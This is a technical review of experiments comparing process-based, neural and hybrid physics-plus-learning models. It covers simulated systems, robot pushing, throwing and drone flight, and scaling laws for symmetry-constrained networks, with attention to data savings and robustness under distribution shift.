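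Augmentation reduced the error under shift by a factor of 11 for the pendulum and about 50 for reaction and diffusion, which removed nearly all of the robustness gap in both. It did little for the circuit, where the error remained 27 times as large as in familiar conditions. Wehenkel and colleagues suggest that the hybrid generates inaccurate training data for the circuit because the circuit's parameters are hard to identify from its behaviour. A second hybrid method, the Hybrid-VAE, also gave large gains for the pendulum and for reaction and diffusion, but none for the circuit.

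These tests shift parameters that appear in the prior. The researchers also shifted the damping, which the prior leaves out, from 0–0.3 in training to 0.3–0.6 in testing, together with the shift in ω. The augmented hybrids still performed much better than the originals, though their advantage shrank as the damping moved further from its training range. The experiment shows that these hybrids can have a large robustness gap. It does not show whether a plain network would have had a higher or lower OOD error, because the only baseline on the simulated systems was the average of the signals.

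### Five systems with perfect and imperfect physics

Ye, Vadhavkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Learning of Hybrid Latent Dynamics*, include a plain network. Their models receive short videos of a simulated system, with no measured angles or speeds, and predict later frames. The imperfect prior leaves out damping for a pendulum and for two masses on a spring. For a bouncing ball, it assumes gravity points down when it may point in any of 16 directions. It confines the force applied to a rigid body to a plane, and it assumes equal masses for a double pendulum. In every case, the shift changes the quantity that the prior gets wrong, for example by using stronger damping or directions of gravity withheld from training.

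One of the two hybrids tested learns a single correction for all systems of a kind. The other, Meta-HyLaD, adapts its correction to each new system using a few sample runs of that system. The neural-only model gets sample runs too, so the difference between it and Meta-HyLaD comes from the prior. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted images, in thousandths, first in familiar conditions and then in shifted ones.

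| System | Perfect physics | Imperfect physics | Neural only | Hybrid, single correction | Meta-HyLaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.31 → 0.62 | 4.38 → 4.94 | 3.36 → 4.02 | 2.26 → 2.99 | 0.30 → 0.25 |
| Masses on a spring | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.88 | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.15 → 0.25 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Bouncing ball | 0.5 → 1.4 | 32.0 → 36.7 | 12.6 → 19.2 | 21.5 → 32.4 | 0.6 → 1.6 |
| Rigid body | 0.37 → 1.26 | 6.46 → 18.23 | 5.01 → 12.29 | 2.90 → 14.41 | 0.74 → 1.74 |
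| Double pendulum | 0.18 → 0.92 | 3.93 → 3.03 | 3.41 → 4.10 | 1.64 → 2.84 | 0.52 → 1.10 |

The imperfect equations alone did worse than the neural network on all five systems in familiar conditions and on four of the five under shift. So a process-based model that omits one effect isn't always the safer choice when conditions change.

On the rigid body, the hybrid with a single learned correction had slightly more than half the network's error in familiar conditions, but a higher error than the network under shift. Testing only on familiar motions would therefore have favored the model that did worse under shift. On the bouncing ball, the hybrid was worse than the network in both conditions. The 12 training directions of gravity form opposite pairs, so they average to zero, and a single correction can do little better than cancel the downward pull that the prior assumes.

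Meta-HyLaD came close to the accuracy of a model with perfect physics in every test, and its OOD error was about 4 to 16 times lower than the neural-only model's. But it adapts to a shift only after seeing data from the new system, which is easier than predicting that system's behaviour in advance. On the pendulum, its error fell from 0.00049 with one sample run to 0.00030 with seven.

The size of Meta-HyLaD's lead also depends on the decoder, which turns the model's internal state into an image. A decoder built from physics suits a hybrid model because the hybrid's state, unlike a neural model's, consists of actual positions and angles. With a learned decoder and the same kind of sample runs, a neural network reached an OOD error of 1.70 on the rigid body, close to Meta-HyLaD's 1.74. On the double pendulum, a network with only a general Hamiltonian structure built in reached 1.18, compared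 with Meta-HyLaD's 1.10. On the bouncing ball, however, no neural baseline got below 14 with any decoder, while Meta-HyLaD's error was 1.6.

Even perfect physics lost accuracy under shift, with errors two to five times as large as in familiar conditions. The equations were still right, but networks had to estimate the parameters and the starting state from images. This fits what Wehenkel and colleagues found about encoders. (On the double pendulum, the imperfect equations had a *negative* robustness gap, because their error fell from 3.93 to 3.03. Meta-HyLaD's error grew, and was still almost three times lower.)

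Ye and colleagues also tested whether a good fit means that the learned term is correct. They trained one version of the hybrid in the usual way, to reconstruct the same video from which it infers the pendulum's parameters, and it did this well. When it predicted a different video of the same pendulum, its image error nearly doubled and the error in its friction term more than tripled, while its estimate of gravity stayed about as accurate. Training the hybrid to predict one video from another largely fixed this. Expert augmentation is vulnerable to the same problem, because it generates new data with a learned term that may fit the training runs without being correct.

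### Giving a wrong equation more weight

Those hybrids add a network to an equation, whereas a physics-informed neural network predicts the trajectory directly and is penalised during training for violating the equation. The theory of such penalties suggests that a wrong equation can help when the penalty has a moderate weight and hurt when the weight is high. Nai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modeling Batch Crystallization Under Uncertainty Using Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, using a simulated paracetamol solution that forms crystals as it cools. Their prior is a set of equations for how quickly crystals appear and grow, with six constants to be learned in training. To make the prior disagree with the data, they introduced a 10% shift in the solubility curve, which gives the amount of paracetamol the solvent can hold at each temperature.

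The weight of the physics penalty in the loss, λ, ranged from 0.01 to 1,000, and another network was trained without the penalty. At λ = 0.01 the penalty made little difference. With 60 training runs and λ between 1 and 10, the mean squared error on test runs fell below 0.0001, more than ten times lower than without the penalty. This happened even though the prior's solubility curve was wrong, because the rest of the prior was right and still ruled out many implausible trajectories. Above λ = 10 the error rose again as the wrong curve pulled predictions away from the data. At λ = 1,000 the network was still more accurate than the equations solved on their own with the reference constants.

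With 10 or fewer training runs, all the models had similar errors. This is surprising because in the bias and variance calculation, a prior helps most when data are scarcest. The penalty may have helped little because it supplies the form of the equations but not the six constants, which the network must also learn from those few runs.

In a separate test with the correct solubility curve, Nai and colleagues used 10 runs with measurements only at the start and end. Without the physics term, the network's predictions followed an arbitrary smooth curve between the two points. The best physics weight λ they tried was 10,000, far higher than the best for the wrong curve. But at λ = 10¹⁰, even the correct equations did harm. Training settled on constants that made nearly all the rates of change zero, which satisfies the equations without fitting the measurements. Engineers therefore can't rely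 on a value of λ that worked well on another dataset.

Nai and colleagues split their runs at random, so the test runs resembled the training runs, and their results cover misspecification only in familiar conditions. The form of the loss gives some idea of what would happen under extrapolation. Suppose the plant switches to a much higher starting temperature. A penalty evaluated only along the training runs doesn't constrain the network at the new temperatures. If the engineer also evaluates the penalty at those temperatures, there are no data to offset the wrong solubility curve, and even a small λ shifts the predictions towards that curve.

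### Data savings in simulated control

The experiments so far mostly hold the amount of training data fixed or vary it without a distribution shift. *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Sigaud and Thome, 2024) is mainly about saving data. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, which often takes a great many trials. The paper uses six standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart or swinging up a two-link arm, with friction added to each. Its method, PhIHP, starts from the frictionless equations and learns the friction as a residual, penalizing the residual's size much as APHYNITY does. It then trains its controller on trajectories generated by this hybrid model, which requires no further trials.

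PhIHP needed 2,000 to 15,000 samples per task, where a sample is one time step of interaction. TD-MPC, which plans with a purely learned model, needed 10,000 to 135,000, and TD3, which uses no model, needed 27,000 to 500,000. TD-MPC needed from 2 times as many samples as PhIHP, on one of the two-link tasks, to 15 times as many, on the cart-and-pole swing-up task.

El Asri and colleagues count the samples each method needs to reach 90% of its own best performance, so these ratios aren't quite data-saving factors. On the cart swing-up, TD3 needed 27,000 samples to reach 90% of its best score of 354. PhIHP's best was 453, so the comparison understates its advantage there. The ratios are easier to interpret where the final scores are close. PhIHP and TD-MPC scored 453 and 460 on the cart swing-up, where the sample ratio was 15, and 371 and 373 on the two-link swing-up, where it was 9.

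It is less clear how much of this saving comes from the prior. El Asri and colleagues attribute it to training the controller on model-generated trajectories. When they removed the controller and planned directly with a learned model, the method needed few samples whether or not the model included physics, though physics improved performance. But training on generated trajectories only works if the model is accurate, and the controller did far worse when trained on trajectories from a purely data-driven model. So the prior seems to save data indirectly, by making the model accurate enough to replace real trials.

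Even a planner with the exact equations, friction included, got the lowest possible score, −500, on one two-link task because it didn't look far enough ahead to find the reward. The study didn't include a planner that used only the frictionless equations, so we can't tell how much the learned friction contributed. It also didn't test the controllers under a deliberate shift, but it reports that the data-driven model still predicted unfamiliar states poorly when the two controllers' scores were equal.

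### Choices that favour the prior

These experimenters all started from the true equations and removed or altered part of them. The missing friction in a pendulum is a smooth function of its speed, which is either an input to the network or can be inferred from its inputs, so a small network can learn it. Someone who models a real river or robot has no true equation to start from, and the missing effects may depend on quantities that nobody measured. A learned term can't reliably reproduce those effects, however much data it is trained on. El Asri and colleagues leave to future work tasks with a larger gap between the equations and the real dynamics.

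Ye and colleagues also tested a much less accurate prior, which left gravity out of the pendulum's equation and kept only the damping. Meta-HyLaD's image error (in thousandths) rose from 0.30 to 3.33, nearly the same as the neural-only model's 3.36. The hybrid still estimated the pendulum's angle and speed better than the network did. Researchers can use a simulation to measure how the benefit shrinks as the prior gets worse, but not to find out how wrong the prior is for a particular real system.

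The experimenters also knew where the test conditions would lie. For the circuit, Wehenkel and colleagues generated artificial data over a range that exactly covered the training and test ranges combined. In practice, an engineer would have to guess that range. If it is too narrow, the encoder is left untrained for the conditions that matter, and if it is too wide, the encoder can become less accurate in familiar conditions.

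They tested their remedy on a real double pendulum, using 21 videos of about 40 seconds each. Friction slows the pendulum during each video, so they trained on the last 16 seconds and tested on the faster motion of the first 12. This time they compared the augmented version of APHYNITY with both the frictionless equations and a purely neural model, and it was more accurate than either, in familiar conditions and under shift. The Hybrid-VAE was numerically unstable on these data, and without augmentation it was less accurate than the neural model. However, the researchers chose the range of speeds for the artificial data by looking at a plot that included the speeds in the test set. The result therefore supports expert augmentation when the user already has a fair idea of how fast the pendulum will move.

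## Robot experiments with measured data

Measurements of a real system can show how wrong a prior is for that system, which a simulation can't do. Pushing objects across a table is a good test because a robot can repeat it thousands of times and engineers have had equations for it since the 1980s. *Combining learned and analytical models for predicting action effects from sensory data* (Kloss, Schaal and Bohg, 2017) compares data-driven, process-based and hybrid models on the same recorded pushes, in familiar conditions and under several kinds of distribution shift.

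### The pushing task and its equations

The pushes come from the MIT Push Dataset, for which a robot pushed eleven flat objects over four surfaces, about 6,000 times per combination. A model receives a depth image of the table, in which each pixel gives a distance, and the pusher's position and movement. It must predict where the object is and how it will move and turn in the next half-second. The dataset has measured motions but no images, so Kloss and colleagues rendered the depth images from the objects' 3D shapes. Rendered images lack a real camera's noise, so the experiment is better evidence about predicting motion than about vision.

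The hand-specified part is a model that Lynch and colleagues published in 1992. Its contact stage determines whether the pusher sticks to the object's edge or slips along it. Friction between the pusher and the object sets a range of directions in which the pusher can move without slipping. The touched point on the object moves with the pusher if the push lies within that range, and otherwise moves along the nearer limit of the range. The motion stage then converts that point's velocity into the movement and rotation of the whole object.

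For a thin ruler pushed broadside at speed u, at a distance b from its middle, the motion stage reduces to

speed of the middle = u · l² / (l² + b²)

rate of turning = u · b / (l² + b²)

The length l measures how strongly friction with the table resists turning compared with sliding. With l = 3 cm, a push at the middle moves the ruler at the pusher's speed without turning it. A push 3 cm off-centre moves the middle at half that speed and turns the ruler.

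The model assumes that the push never accelerates the object, that the object presses evenly on the table, and that friction is the same everywhere. The recorded pushes often violate the assumptions about pressure and friction, and objects do accelerate when the pusher moves faster than about 50 mm/s.

Kloss and colleagues trained four networks that process the image in the same way and differ in how they predict the motion:

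- *Neural* uses more network layers and no equations.
- *Hybrid* estimates the contact point, the orientation of the object's edge there and whether the pusher touches the object at all. It feeds these estimates and the measured push into both stages of the equations.
- *Simple* keeps only the motion stage, and a network estimates the velocity of the touched point.
- *Error* is *hybrid* with a residual correction added to its output.

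Two baselines receive the true position, contact point and friction values instead of the image. *Physics* is the full set of equations, and *neural dyn* is a network trained on the same true inputs.

### Data savings at a familiar speed

All the training pushes were at 20 mm/s. The table gives the error in the predicted movement as a percentage of the average movement, which was about 3 mm in the first two columns and 4.4 mm in the last.

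| Model | 2,500 examples | 190,000 examples | Held-out angles and contact points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural* | 33.6 | 17.4 | 16.5 |
| *Hybrid* | 25.4 | 19.3 | 15.6 |
| *Simple* | 32.3 | 19.3 | 16.4 |
| *Error* | 24.7 | 18.4 | 15.6 |
| *Neural dyn* (true inputs) | 32.6 | 19.2 | 18.1 |
| *Physics* (true inputs, no training) | 18.95 | 18.95 | 14.6 |

*Neural*, *simple* and *neural dyn* needed more than 20,000 examples to match the error that *hybrid* reached with 2,500, a data-saving factor of more than 8. *Neural* reached an error of 17.4% with 190,000 examples. *Hybrid* never got that low, so there is no factor at that level, though the two differ by only about 0.06 mm at that point. The *error* model combined the early advantage of the equations with some of the later improvement.

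*Physics* was slightly more accurate than *hybrid* even when *hybrid* had 190,000 training examples, but *physics* received the true contact point while *hybrid* had to estimate it from an image. *Neural dyn* received the same inputs as *physics*, so comparing those two is fairer. After training on 190,000 pushes, *neural dyn* was still only about as accurate as *physics*, which needed no training pushes once someone had measured the friction.

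*Simple* contains half of the equations but barely reduced the data needed to predict movement. It somewhat reduced the data needed to predict rotation, where its error with 2,500 examples was 54%, compared with 63% for *neural* and 46% for *hybrid*.

### New contacts, speeds and shapes

For the last column of the table, Kloss and colleagues withheld all pushes at three angles and at a set of contact points, and trained on about 114,000 of the rest. The withheld values lie inside the training range, so this shift only requires interpolation. The withheld pushes are also easier to predict, since even *physics* has a lower error on them, so the difference between columns doesn't measure robustness. Comparing each model with *physics* on the same pushes is more informative. *Neural* was 1.6 percentage points better than *physics* on familiar pushes and 1.9 points worse on the withheld ones.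 Kloss and colleagues suspect that *neural* did better on familiar pushes because it had memorised particular pushes, including noise in the measured positions, rather than learned more accurate dynamics.

*Hybrid* led *neural* only slightly here, 15.6% to 16.5%, but by much more with less training data, 20.3% to 38.7%. On this mild shift, a large training set provided most of the prior's benefit.

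To test extrapolation, the researchers applied the models trained at 20 mm/s to pushes at 10 to 150 mm/s. *Neural*, the most accurate model at the training speed, quickly became very inaccurate, and its rotation error rose to more than 88% of the error from always predicting no movement. *Hybrid* stayed close to *physics*. Both lost some accuracy at high speeds, where an object can slide on after it leaves the pusher.

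*Hybrid* did better because both ruler formulas multiply the speed u by a factor that depends only on the contact, so doubling the speed doubles the predicted motion. The contact stage has the same property. The layers in *neural* add up weighted inputs and can't multiply one input by another. Xu and colleagues showed that such a network continues in a straight line outside its training range. The correct law for any single contact is also a straight line in u, but the slope differs between contacts. Training at one speed gives the network little information about those slopes, except through pushes that start or stop during the half-second.

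In *simple*, the push passes through ordinary network layers before it reaches the equations, and these layers do not preserve the multiplication. Its movement predictions got worse at higher speeds, but its rotation error grew much less than *neural*'s because the motion stage still links rotation to movement.

This shift is partly artificial because the dataset already contained the faster pushes, and an engineer who wanted a good model at 100 mm/s would train on them. The result matters more for conditions that nobody has recorded.

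To test the models on unseen shapes, Kloss and colleagues trained them on one, two or three objects, with about 35,000 examples each time, and tested them on ellipses and triangles. *Neural* was consistently the worst at predicting rotation, and it improved the most when the training set included an object of the test shape. The models differed less in predicting movement, except that *simple* did particularly badly on triangles. All the models were about ten times less accurate at locating triangles than ellipses. The equations describe how an object moves once its position is known, so they couldn't help locate it.

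### How a residual correction weakens extrapolation

*Error* contains all the equations in *hybrid*, yet it lost accuracy on pushes faster than 50 mm/s. Its correction comes from ordinary network layers that receive the push as an input, so the correction extrapolates as badly as *neural* does. *Error* lost less accuracy than *neural* because the correction was small compared with the output of the equations.

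Kloss and colleagues also tried two other versions of *error*. During training, *error* blocks the correction from influencing the image-processing layers, and *error-grad* removes that block. *Error-norm* gives the correction the direction of the push but not its speed.

| Model | Movement error at 20 mm/s | Rank on faster pushes |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural* | 17.4% | 4 |
| *Error-grad* | 17.9% | 5 |
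| *Error-norm* | 18.3% | 2 |
| *Error* | 18.4% | 3 |
| *Hybrid* | 19.3% | 1 |

The ranking on faster pushes is nearly the reverse of the ranking at 20 mm/s. Choosing among the three corrections by their error at the familiar speed would mean picking *error-grad*, which did worse on faster pushes than a network without any equations. Kloss and colleagues suggest that *error-grad* relies more heavily on its correction. *Error-norm* lost almost no accuracy at 20 mm/s. It extrapolated much better than *error*, because its correction ignores speed and so can't grow with it, but not as well as *hybrid*.

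### False contact points under a wrong friction value

The researchers also gave the equations a wrong value of l, 1.5 or 3 times the true one. This kind of error is realistic. *Model-Based Adaptive Precision Control for Tabletop Planar Pushing Under Uncertain Dynamics* (2025) notes that mass, centre of mass and surface friction are often hard to measure outside the laboratory, and that small errors in them can make analytical methods much less accurate. Each cell in the table gives the movement error and then the rotation error, in percent.

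| Value of l | *Physics* | *Hybrid* | *Error* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.0 / 35.4 | 19.3 / 36.1 | 18.4 / 34.6 |
| 1.5 times too large | 23.9 / 46.1 | 20.7 / 40.5 | 19.2 / 35.9 |
| 3 times too large | 35.6 / 80.1 | 25.1 / 66.9 | 19.6 / 37.2 |

Training compensated for much of the effect of the wrong l in *hybrid* and nearly all of it in *error*. *Hybrid* can't change l, but it can change the contact point it passes to the equations, and Kloss and colleagues found that it placed the contact in the wrong position.

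The ruler formulas show why this works, and why it works better for movement than for rotation. Suppose the true values are l = 3 cm and b = 2 cm, but the equations use l = 4.5 cm. If the network outputs b = 3 cm, the ratio of b to l is correct and so is the predicted speed of the middle, but the predicted rate of turning is only two-thirds of the true rate. No value of b can fully correct this, because with l = 4.5 cm the formula can't produce the true rate at that pushing speed. The measured errors follow the same pattern. With l three times too large, the movement error of *hybrid* rose by about a third, while its rotation error nearly doubled.

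Kloss and colleagues see an advantage in *hybrid* because people can inspect and interpret its estimated contact points, but this advantage depends on the rest of the equations being right. With the wrong friction value, the contact points were wrong even where the predicted motion was fairly accurate. The contact points in *error* were even further off, although its residual correction might have compensated for the wrong friction value instead. A later section describes how errors in river models can be hidden in a similar way.

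### Throwing objects into boxes

Robots that act on a model's predictions give a more practical test. In *TossingBot*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to pick objects from a bin and throw them into boxes beyond its reach. The prior is the textbook projectile formula, which gives the release speed needed to reach a box. It ignores air resistance and assumes that the gripper holds each object at its centre of mass. A screwdriver held by the shaft swings forward on release and flies too far. The hybrid therefore uses a network to predict a correction to the release speed, based on the object and how it is grasped.

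Each model trained for 15,000 attempts. The table gives the percentage of throws by the real robot that landed in the right box.

| Model | Familiar objects | New objects | New box positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, pre-trained on the formula | 54.2 | 52.0 | 32.7 |
| Formula only | 61.3 | 58.5 | 62.2 |
| Formula plus correction | 84.7 | 82.3 | 83.9 |

New objects cost all three models about the same, between 2 and 3 percentage points. The prior raised accuracy on them without reducing the robustness gap. New box positions cost the learned model more than 20 points and had almost no effect on the other two. The formula contains the distance to the box, but it contains nothing about an object's shape or weight, so it protected the robot only against the change in position. (The comparison across columns is approximate, since the position test used four training boxes rather than twelve.)

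Zeng and colleagues first trained the learned model in this table to imitate the formula, so it isn't fully data-driven. They tested a network without this pre-training only in simulation, where it succeeded on 42% of throws with familiar objects, compared with 56% for the pre-trained one. The gap between the hybrid and a network with no physics is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

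The simulation understated the value of the correction. There, the formula alone succeeded on 83% of throws and the hybrid on 89%, a gain of 6 points. On the real robot, the correction added 23 points. The simulator had no air resistance and only approximate friction, so it left out much of what the correction had to learn. The objects also differed, which may account for some of the gap.

Unlike the correction in *error*, this one still worked under the shift. But the shift was probably milder, because the new boxes had to be within range of the same arm, while the fastest pushes were 7.5 times as fast as those in training. The measure is also more forgiving, since a throw counts as a success if it lands anywhere in a 25 by 15 cm opening.

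### Flying in stronger wind

Neither of these robots adjusted its correction to new conditions once training was over. Neural-Fly, a drone controller, does so many times per second. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, start from standard equations of flight and add a learned estimate of the force from the wind:

wind force = φ₁(state) · a₁ + φ₂(state) · a₂ + …

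A network learns the functions φ in advance from the drone's speed, orientation and motor commands. The coefficients a depend on the wind, and the controller updates them during flight from its recent errors. This form is a structural prior because it assumes that every wind condition is a different mixture of the same few patterns.

The training data consisted of 12 minutes of flight in six constant winds of up to 6.1 m/s. The researchers then flew the drone around a figure-eight in winds of up to 12.1 m/s. The table gives its average distance from the intended path.

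| Controller | 4.2 m/s (familiar) | 12.1 m/s (OOD) | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Fly | 3.7 cm | 8.7 cm | 5.0 cm |
| Neural-Fly, trained on another drone | 4.4 cm | 9.4 cm | 5.0 cm |
| Neural-Fly without the network | 5.7 cm | 11.2 cm | 5.5 cm |
| INDI | 5.9 cm | 10.1 cm | 4.2 cm |
| L1 | 5.2 cm | 21.3 cm | 16.1 cm |
| Non-adaptive nonlinear controller | 9.9 cm | 21.6 cm | 11.7 cm |

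INDI and L1 are established adaptive controllers that estimate the disturbing force directly, without a learned model. Neural-Fly had the lowest error in both winds, but INDI had the smallest robustness gap. Neural-Fly's lead over INDI shrank from 37% to 14% when the wind was outside the training range, so the learned functions still helped there, but less.

All the controllers O'Connell and colleagues tested had hand-specified equations, so their experiment measures what learning adds to physics. Twelve minutes is very little flight data, but calculating how much data the equations saved would require a purely learned controller for comparison. Like Meta-HyLaD in the simulations, the controller also had data from the new conditions to adapt to.

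### Recent comparisons on real robots

Three-way comparisons on real robots are still uncommon. In one recent example, *NanoBench* (Ullah and Baca, 2026), models predict half a second of flight by a small drone, the Crazyflie, from its starting state and motor commands. The models train on flights that excite the drone at many frequencies and are tested on flights along circles, stars and other paths.

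The position error, summed over 50 time steps (half a second), was 4.41 m for the equations with a learned correction (the hybrid), 5.68 m for a feedforward network and 5.92 m for a recurrent one. These totals average 9, 11 and 12 cm per step. The equations alone were the most accurate one step ahead, but their predictions then diverged, so the hybrid had the lowest out-of-distribution error over the full half-second. The benchmark has no matching test on familiar flights, so it can't be used to measure a robustness gap. The shift may also be mild, because engineers design excitation flights to cover a wide range of motion.

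*Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026) tests a real quadrotor on both familiar and more aggressive flights, but it doesn't include a purely learned model. The standard equations had a position error of 9.7 cm on the familiar flights and 11.4 cm on the more aggressive ones. A hybrid, which adds a learned correction to the equations, had errors of 6.7 cm and 9.3 cm. As in the invented sliding example, the hybrid was more accurate in both conditions but had the larger robustness gap, 2.6 cm compared with 1.7 cm.

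The form of the correction also affects generalisation. Mower, Zong and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics*, compared corrections to the equations for a real seven-jointed arm. Short formulas found by symbolic regression, a search over mathematical expressions, generalised substantially better than neural networks, which tended to overfit. This fits the pushing results, where limiting what the correction could depend on improved extrapolation.

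Current work on pushing includes both hybrid and mostly learned models. Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2025), in *ActivePusher*, use a deliberately coarse version of the equations, with a fixed friction value and a pusher that never slips, and train a network to correct it. They report consistent gains in data efficiency over their baselines, but their robot also chooses the most informative pushes to practise, so the gains can't be attributed to the equations alone. *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) instead trains a contact model on 400,000 short transitions. Its system completed 99 or 100 of 100 simulated pushing tasks in each of three training runs, which shows that a mostly learned model can perform very well when examples are easy to collect.

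The networks in the 2017 pushing study had only a few million parameters, and robotics now uses much larger ones. In *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) report that the field now includes foundation models trained on images, language and actions. They argue that physics should complement these models because real robot data remain expensive and large open datasets are scarce. They also find few systematic comparisons of ways to combine priors. Larger networks might narrow some of the gaps that Kloss and colleagues measured, but the limits on extrapolating beyond the training data still apply.

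Hybrids of physics and learned models remain common in drone control. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) adds a neural correction to rigid-body equations and trains it during operation. Sometimes the physics reduces computation rather than improving accuracy or reducing the data needed. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) reports that a controller with a physically constrained correction tracked its path as well as one with an unconstrained correction on the same hardware, but used one-twentieth of the computation.

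## Learning curves for symmetry constraints at small and large scale

In the pushing experiment, the hybrid was well ahead of the plain network after 2,500 examples and slightly behind it after 190,000. If priors generally follow this pattern, they are useful only when data is scarce. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on symmetries, because a symmetry can be exactly true. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces in it, and no amount of data will contradict that. So if the benefit of building in that symmetry disappears at large scale, the network has most likely learned the symmetry from the data.

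Early results were mixed. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer, which treats an image as a set of patches and has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, and overtook them only when trained on 14 million to 300 million. In 2021, Batzner and colleagues introduced NequIP, a rotationally equivariant network that predicts the forces between atoms. They reported that it matched other molecular models with up to a thousand times less data.

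The NequIP figure is a best case, and the other models differed from NequIP in more than symmetry. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* reproduces a narrower comparison from the NequIP work that varies only the rotation order, which sets how much directional detail the network's internal features carry. On a dataset of water structures, orders 1 to 3 gave lower errors than order 0, which has no directional features, and their errors also fell faster as the training set grew. But directional features add parameters, and according to the review, the gain in efficiency often disappears when researchers control for the number of parameters.

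### Head starts and steeper slopes

A scaling law is a power law, such as the learning curve error = a·n^(−b), fitted to the errors of many training runs so that researchers can predict the error of a larger one. Taking logarithms gives

log(error) = log(a) − b·log(n)

which is a straight line with slope −b. A prior can lower this line, tilt it or do both. The invented figures below show the error in centimetres for a network that predicts how far a box slides, without a prior and with three different ones.

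| Model | 100 pushes | 10,000 pushes | 1,000,000 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior (b = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Prior, same slope (b = 0.5) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Prior, steeper slope (b = 0.75) | 5 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| Prior, shallower slope (b = 0.375) | 5 | 0.89 | 0.16 |

With 100 pushes, all three priors halve the error and have a data-saving factor of 4, so a test at that scale alone can't tell them apart. With a million pushes, the factor is still 4 for the prior that keeps the same slope, but it is 400 for the one with the steeper slope and 0.4 for the one with the shallower slope, which means the model now needs more data with that last prior than without it. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" in effect predicts that hand-built knowledge usually ends up like the prior with the shallower slope.

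Larger studies also vary the number of parameters N. They train networks of many sizes on various amounts of data D and fit

error = A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term is the error from having too small a network, and the second is the error from training it on too little data. Some versions add a constant for error that no model can remove, but the two studies below set it to zero. The computation C needed for training is roughly proportional to N·D, so on a fixed budget, a bigger network means a shorter training run. With the best split between the two, both terms shrink at the same rate as C grows, and the lowest achievable error is proportional to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β).

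### Colliding objects with and without built-in symmetry

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to simulated collisions. Between 3 and 10 rigid objects fall and hit one another, and a network receives their surfaces at two moments and predicts their positions at a third. The researchers compared an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with a transformer of similar design that had equivariance under rotations, reflections and translations built in. Gravity would normally break the rotational symmetry, so they supplied its direction as an input that rotates with the scene.

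The ordinary transformer also had built-in priors. Both networks treat the pieces of surface as unordered, have information on which pieces belong to the same object, and move each object rigidly. Enforcing rigidity substantially improved performance in early trials. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding one more prior to several others.

With practically unlimited data and budgets between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the fitted mean squared errors were

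ordinary: 1.03·C^(−0.268)

equivariant: 0.14·C^(−0.236)

The equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary one at every compute budget. The confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap, so Brehmer and colleagues describe the advantage as roughly constant. Taken at face value, the fitted lines show the ratio of the errors falling from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and they would cross at around 10²⁷ operations. That is eight orders of magnitude beyond the data, too far to predict a crossing, though the study can't rule one out.

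When the slope is this shallow, halving the error takes much more computation. By the same fits, an ordinary transformer needs about 12 times as much computation to match an equivariant one trained with 10¹⁸ operations. These are theoretical operation counts, but current hardware runs ordinary transformers more efficiently, and two models with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in actual training time. Much of the twelvefold advantage might therefore be lost in practice, at least until someone optimises the equivariant code.

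The best balance between network size and training data also differs between the two networks. With ten times the computation, the best ordinary transformer is about twice as large and trains on five times as much data, while the best equivariant one is roughly five times as large and trains on roughly twice as much data. A comparison at a single network size or training length could therefore favour either network.

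To measure data savings, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples from roughly 370 to 37 million. The equivariant network's lead over an ordinary transformer widened substantially as the training set shrank. They then trained the ordinary transformer with data augmentation, showing it each example in a new random position and orientation on every pass through the data. Augmentation made it as data-efficient as the equivariant network when training sets were small and it made thousands of passes, but made no difference when it made only one pass.

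So getting the data saving from this symmetry requires knowing which transformations leave the physics unchanged, but not building the symmetry into the architecture. Augmentation puts that knowledge into the training examples instead, as pre-training on a simulator does with a physical formula. This works well for symmetries because producing correctly transformed examples takes very little computation.

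### Steeper slopes for molecular force fields

A molecular force field predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each atom from their positions and elements. The training data come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but slow. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures in a single pass over the data. All four repeatedly pass information between neighbouring atoms. The last column of the table follows from the compute exponent γ.

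| Network | Treatment of rotations | Data exponent β | Compute exponent γ | Extra compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None built in | 0.31 | 0.14 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.39 | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotations don't change | 0.50 | 0.26 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Equivariant features of higher order | 0.75 | 0.40 | 6 times |

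Here the prior gives a steeper slope, and the gap between eSEN and the unconstrained network widens as scale increases. The slopes ranked the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware instead of theoretical operations, so the slowness of equivariant code is a weaker objection here. They conclude that researchers should not rely on the network to learn symmetries, especially at large scale.

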